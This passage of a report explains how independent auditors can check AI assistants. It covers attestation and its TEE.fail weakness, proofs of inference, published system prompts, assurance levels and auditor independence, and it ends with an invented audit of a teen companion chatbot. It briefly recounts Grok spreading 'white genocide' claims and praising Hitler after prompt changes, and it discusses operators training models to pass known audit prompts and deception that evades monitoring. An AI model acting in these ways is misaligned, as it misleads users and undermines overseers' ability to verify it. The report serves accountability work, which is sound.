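Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for some Pixel phone features. Cai and colleagues point out that attestation moves the user's trust from the service provider to the hardware maker. That is a bigger change for WhatsApp, which relies on chips from AMD and Nvidia, than for Apple and Google, which design their own.

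A hash of the software identifies the model only if it covers the weights. It must cover the system prompt too, which an operator might load separately. If the software contains a router, the attestation may confirm that the router is genuine without showing which model it chose. Attestation is also vulnerable to someone with physical access to the server, such as an operator that owns its servers. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses access to a server's memory to recover keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations.

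These systems also make some other audits harder. They exist mainly to keep conversations private from the company, and Apple says its servers delete a request once they have answered it. An auditor could have good evidence about which software ran but no log of what it told the user. The user's own copy might be the only record of the advice about her medicine.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

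An operator can, in principle, prove that a particular set of weights produced a reply without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each reply, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights generated that reply, which others can check without learning the weights. If an auditor has tested the model behind that commitment, users could confirm that their replies came from the same model.

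Producing these proofs takes too long to be practical for a consumer assistant. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a system described in 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token to produce them for Llama 2 7B, a small model. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take about six days.

Published accounts of a second system, zkLLM, disagree about what its reported times measure. For Llama 2 13B, it needed two steps of 986 and 803 seconds. TOPLOC describes the second as the time to check a proof, while DiFR describes it as the time to produce one. DiFR's reading fits better with Chauvin and colleagues' statement that zkLLM's proofs take several minutes to generate. Both TOPLOC and DiFR multiply these times by 2,000 tokens, which gives about 23 and 18 days. That may be too pessimistic, because an operator should have to commit to its weights only once and might be able to prove a whole reply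 together. But even 803 seconds, over 13 minutes, is far too long to wait in a chat. An auditor could still choose a few replies at random for the operator to prove afterwards.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Who must cooperate | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | Nobody, if the auditor has a reference | The replies differ from the reference or from earlier ones | The cause, and substitutions that are rare or subtle |
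| Token probabilities | An operator that returns them | Something changed, and roughly when | What changed, and whether the app changed too |
| Recomputation | The operator, unless the weights are public; it must also record activations or a seed | A reply fits the named model and full prompt | Replies that nobody checks; with activations alone, which model chose the words |
| Attestation | The operator and the hardware maker | Which software the server loaded | Weights and prompts outside the hash, and physical attacks |
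| Proof of inference | The operator | The committed weights produced the computation | Whether the auditor tested those weights, and anything the proof omits, such as filters |

### Published system prompts

An operator can also publish its system prompt, which takes almost no effort but provides weaker evidence. Anthropic has published the main prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public can see each revision.

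According to Chauvin and colleagues, modified prompts reached Grok's users on X in three incidents in 2025. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The bad update came in July, after xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompt, when Grok praised Hitler. xAI said old code had reintroduced instructions the company no longer meant to use. The published prompt could not protect users from instructions that reached Grok by another route.

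Publishing the system prompt still helps an auditor. She can see when the official wording changed, repeat her tests after an important revision, and use the text when she builds a copy of the product. She can also try to extract the prompt from the live assistant and compare it with the published version, although the assistant may invent or omit parts of it.

To check properly whether the published instructions are the ones the model receives, an auditor needs the operator's records. If each log entry includes a hash of the complete instructions sent to the model, she can hash the published version and compare the two. The log would need separate fields for parts that vary between users, such as the date or a stored memory. Otherwise the hashes would differ even when the operator had published its standing instructions accurately.

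## Carrying out and judging an independent audit

An auditor combines evidence from logs of what an assistant told individual users, covert tests of what it tells a stranger, and identity checks of which model answered. She first settles the criteria and scope and obtains access. She then gathers the evidence, compares it with the stated criteria, writes up her findings, and signs and publishes an opinion. Later she should check whether the operator fixed the problems she found.

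### Criteria and scope

Audit criteria have to be specific enough for an auditor to tell when an assistant fails them. For example, "protects young users" is too vague to test, so a criterion might instead be "gives the number of a crisis line in the same reply". An auditor can take criteria from a law, a technical standard or the operator's own promises, but an operator that promises little will easily pass an audit based on its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is not yet an agreed set of sufficiently detailed criteria for the most capable AI systems.

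The scope sets out which product, versions, dates, users and risks the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses the part she examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. She might audit a companion app's text chat and miss its voice mode, or approve a system prompt that the operator rewrites the following week.

She also has to decide whether to examine the operator's controls, the outcomes (what the assistant tells people) or both. California's audits mainly cover controls, but an assistant can fail users even when its operator has every control in place. And an assistant that passes a test of outcomes today may fail after the next update if its operator has no controls.

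### A trial on two systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure that covers both. They call it "assurance" and reserve "audit" for an examination of outcomes, which is nearly the reverse of California's usage. A report's title is therefore a poor guide to what its author examined.

The assessor identifies the people who led, designed, built, deployed and used the system, and those it affects. She interviews them and collects data, code and documents. She then rates each stage of the system's life twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system gets one of four grades:

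1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging documents, interviewing four employees, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven people. They also presented it to six experts. They report early evidence, which they call exploratory, that the procedure is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system.

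The two trials are weak evidence for using the procedure on a chatbot. The researchers applied their own method and revised it between the trials, and the first system was no longer in use. Neither trial included interviews with people the system affected, such as applicants for housing, although the procedure lists these interviews. The individual ratings also count equally, so a companion app's failure to respond to suicidal users could carry no more weight than a gap in its business planning. The first grade is still useful because it gives an assessor something to publish when an operator won't let her see enough.

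### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues compare black-box access with two deeper kinds. White-box access gives auditors the weights and activations and lets them retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives them the code, training data, internal test results and details of how the company deploys the system.

One argument is that an auditor who can only send prompts will mostly find the failures she thought to look for, because users can type far more than she can test. She also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. An operator that learns her questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

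An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the reply, which makes it much easier to find prompts that cause failures. She can retrain the model on a few examples to see whether harmful abilities suppressed by earlier training return. She can also look for the causes of a behaviour, such as an assistant telling conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only supply examples of this. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations would be stronger evidence that the assistant does not flatter users in this way, but she would need a very good detector to be sure that no trace was there.

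*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* views black-box access more favourably, because such access works on any model and avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders more. But the paper treats it only as a minimum, so it does not really contradict Casper and colleagues.

For an audit of private use, the most valuable access is to the operator's records. An auditor with access to the weights may find a failure that no tester would have provoked, but can't learn from them how often users write messages that provoke it.

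### Leaks and private conversations

Operators object that deeper access could leak their models and trade secrets. When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They propose letting auditors run their analyses on the operator's servers without copying the model's weights, or work at its offices, under confidentiality contracts like those in finance. They add that auditors may be less of a risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

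Auditors also need to keep their test prompts secret, so that the operator cannot train its model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

Protecting the operator's secrets doesn't protect users' privacy. An auditor who reads a teenager's conversation still intrudes on the teenager. She can reduce the intrusion by reading a small random sample on the operator's premises, with names removed, or by starting from automated summaries. If the operator's software picks the sample or writes the summaries, she has to check that software too.

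### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column gives their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access and length | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several model versions through the API, with filters on and off; a few documents and interviews; weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps in policies; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
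| 2, moderate | Some model internals, incident records, test logs, interviews across departments; months | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models' weights, training data, internal messages about safety; several years | Most concealment | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
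| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout, surprise inspections, several separate teams; continuous | Deliberate deception | Evasion methods unknown to experts | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all the most capable systems and the second for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only the first was achievable, but expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. They concede that work at the first level would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

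They want auditors to cover risks including addiction to AI and help with self-harm. But the access they list as typical for the two lower levels covers training and test logs, not users' conversations, so an auditor could reach the second level without knowing how often an assistant failed suicidal users.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants use two levels of assurance, and the wording of an opinion usually shows which one applies. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, and states her conclusion directly: "In our opinion, the operator complied in all material respects." For limited assurance, she does less, often relying on enquiries and comparisons, and writes that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the operator did not comply. This is easier to write when she has checked less, because she is less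 likely to have found a problem.

An auditor who finds a serious failure can give an adverse opinion. If the failure is confined to one area, she can give a qualified opinion, which approves the rest. If she could not get enough evidence, she can decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues think that when a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

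The operator should see a draft so that it can point out the auditor's factual errors, but it should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the operator's objections recorded.

An auditor can give an unfavourable opinion without claiming that the company is wrong. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its objections included the small sample and the wording of a survey about how people used the model. The risk might have been as low as Anthropic claimed, but METR did not think the survey gave much evidence of that.

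### Publication and follow-up

A company may have reviewed an evaluation of its model before the evaluation was published. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post so readers could take it into account.

An audit of an assistant can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and become invalid when they change. Agreeing on which changes matter is difficult, because no assistant would stay certified for long if every edit to its system prompt cancelled the certificate.

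At the follow-up, the auditor should use new test conversations alongside the old ones, because an operator that has seen the failed conversations can fix those and nothing else.

### Who pays and who chooses

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. A fee that doesn't depend on the result only partly protects an auditor's independence, because an auditor who gives bad news may not get next year's contract. Other professions treat a firm as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those limits, since so few companies build the most capable systems.

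They suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. They also want the field to find ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the client. For example, a regulator could pick the auditor and pay her from a levy on operators, although she would then depend on the regulator.

The consulting firm Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider that works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such ties. Accenture may do careful work, but a harsh report could lose it far more business than the evaluation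 contract.

### Illinois and the supply of auditors

The yearly catastrophic risk audits in Illinois's SB 315 have made the shortage of auditors a subject of political argument. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the largest AI developers will have to demonstrate that their safety processes work as intended, whereas earlier laws mostly required them to describe those processes. The firms that carry out these audits may well bid for California's child safety audits too.

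NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the audit duty an impossible obligation because it relies on auditors and standards that do not exist. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, finds this argument weak because the profession has until 2028 to prepare and the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. This narrow scope makes the audit feasible, but it also means a developer with a vague framework can pass easily.

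The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a column by two founders of an AI assurance company, says the law requires competence but no licence, certificate or register. Accounting firms know how to audit controls and can hire technical experts, but they still have to work that expertise into a method that meets auditing standards. Evaluation groups have the expertise, but many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The columnists think the law forbids such audits. They may be reading it too broadly, since by their own account it bans a shared financial interest, and a research relationship need not involve one. The columnists also stand to gain if a new profession of AI auditors emerges.

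Even a qualified auditor lacks fully reliable tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as systems become more complex.

### Evaluators inside the companies

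In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Their companies also signed the White House accord, which mentions external auditors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should examine the confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.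 Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

Reuters also reports that METR still cannot see customer data. This protects users, but it means that even the evaluators with the most access cannot read what Claude told users.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models in training and in use inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can report what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms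 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

These limits fit the earlier definition in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. An evaluator can do this well without learning whether the company kept its promises to users.

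Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, some of their former colleagues may now tell evaluators less.

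### What compulsory audits have produced

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that very few audits can be published even when the law requires them. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to choose job candidates in the city have had to get a yearly bias audit and post a summary online. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of one group and the highest rate is 50%, the ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

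For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or weren't covered by it, because the law applies only if an employer's tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges that for itself. Adam's Law similarly lets operators judge whether an update is substantial and raises the risk to children.

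Companies published the first audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in late 2024, and large accounting firms carried out most of them. The Commission's rules require auditors to provide reasonable assurance and a separate conclusion on each duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers learn more from the individual conclusions.

Those audits were weakest on the duties that matter most for assistants. An auditor can easily check whether a platform publishes an archive of advertisements, but has much more trouble judging whether it has reduced the risk to users' mental well-being, because the DSA does not define how much reduction is enough. Auditors often relied on benchmarks the companies supplied, and some gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating.

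Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar of platform law, warned in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits would push companies towards whatever they could standardise and count. An assistant's operator could likewise count the crisis messages it displays but not the suicidal users it misses. X also left Grok out of three consecutive risk reports even though yearly audits were already compulsory.

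### An invented audit of a companion chatbot

Suppose the operator of a companion chatbot for teenagers promises on its website, "If a young person talks about suicide, we connect them to help." An auditor checks whether the operator did this in October 2028.

**Criterion and scope.** Before seeing any results, she and the operator agree on a test. The chatbot must offer a direct connection to a crisis line by its next reply in at least 95% of conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts. The 95% threshold is a judgement, so she will publish it with her reasons. The audit covers English text chats but not voice mode.

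**Documents.** The operator's protocol relies on a filter that scores each message and displays a crisis button when the score is above a set threshold. Before its last release, the operator tested the filter on 500 suicidal messages, each a single, explicit sentence, and the button appeared for 498 of them.

**Live conversations.** The auditor writes 200 scripts and runs each once from accounts that the product treats as a child's. The operator's lawyers know which accounts are the auditor's, so that nobody calls the police, but the staff who run the chatbot do not. The chatbot refers the child to help in 99 of the 100 scripts where the child states the intention plainly, but in only 71 of the 100 where the child hints at it late in a long role-play.

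**Sampled logs.** The operator still holds two million of the month's conversations, and users have deleted another 12%. The auditor draws a random sample from each of three bands of filter scores. Trained readers examine the samples on the operator's premises, with names removed. If a conversation suggests that a child may still be in danger, they tell the operator the same day.

| Band | Conversations | Read | Suicidal thoughts | Referred | Estimate for the band |
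|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 400 | 360 | 356 | 3,600 cases, 3,560 referred |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 8 | 800 cases, 80 referred |
| All others | 1,976,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | No cases found |

The chatbot referred 99% of children in the real cases that the filter flagged, which was the only rate the operator had been measuring. Across all bands, it referred an estimated 3,640 of 4,400 children, or 83%. Sampling error puts this rate between about 80% and 86%, but it could be much lower. By the rule of three, the largest band could still hold almost 2,000 more real cases that the readers' sample missed. If the chatbot referred none of those children, the rate would be 57%.

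The auditor checks which model produced the chatbot's replies. The chatbot runs on models with public weights. In a random sample of 300 log entries, 276 list the model in the operator's documents and 24 list a smaller one that the router uses in the evening. The auditor recomputes 60 replies drawn from both groups, using activations the operator had stored, and each is consistent with the model listed in its entry. The logs for her own accounts show that only the larger model had answered her, because she had tested in the morning. She repeats the 100 scripts with hints in the evening until the smaller model has answered them all, and it refers the child in 69 of them. The smaller model is therefore probably not the cause.

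**Finding.** She connects the criterion, the evidence, the cause and the consequence:

> The operator's filter scores each message separately and often misses a child who hints at suicide over several messages. We estimate that in October 2028 the chatbot failed to refer children to help in about 760 conversations, and possibly many more. The operator's tests used only explicit single messages, so they could not have revealed this.

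**Opinion.** The result is far below 95%, so she gives an adverse opinion with reasonable assurance:

> In our opinion, the operator's claim was incorrect for English text conversations in October 2028. The chatbot offered a crisis line in an estimated 83% of the conversations in which a child expressed suicidal thoughts, and the true share may be lower. We could not examine conversations that users had deleted, and we did not examine the voice mode.

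If she had stopped after the documents, she could truthfully have written that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the operator lacked a working referral protocol. Many parents would have taken that as support for the claim.

**Publication and follow-up.** The operator corrects a date in the draft, publishes the opinion in full, and then changes the filter to read whole conversations. In March 2029 the auditor returns with 100 new scripts and a new sample of logs. She also counts how often the button now interrupts harmless chats, because children who see it constantly may learn to ignore it.

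### Questions for a published audit summary

- Who chose the auditor, who paid, and what other business does the auditor do with the operator?
- What were the criteria, who wrote them, and could the assistant have failed them?
- Which app, model versions, languages, age groups and dates did the audit cover, and did it include voice?
- Did the auditor test what the assistant tells people, or only confirm that the operator has policies and runs its own tests?
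- Did she use the app that customers use, and could the operator recognise her accounts or see her prompts in advance?
- Did she read real conversations, who drew the sample, and how many had users already deleted?
- Did she look for failures among the conversations that the filter had not flagged?
- How did she confirm that the model she tested was the one answering users?
- Does the conclusion begin with "in our opinion" or with "nothing came to our attention"?
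- What did the operator refuse to show her, and who could remove or rewrite parts of the report?
- What has the operator changed since the audit, and has anyone tested the assistant again?
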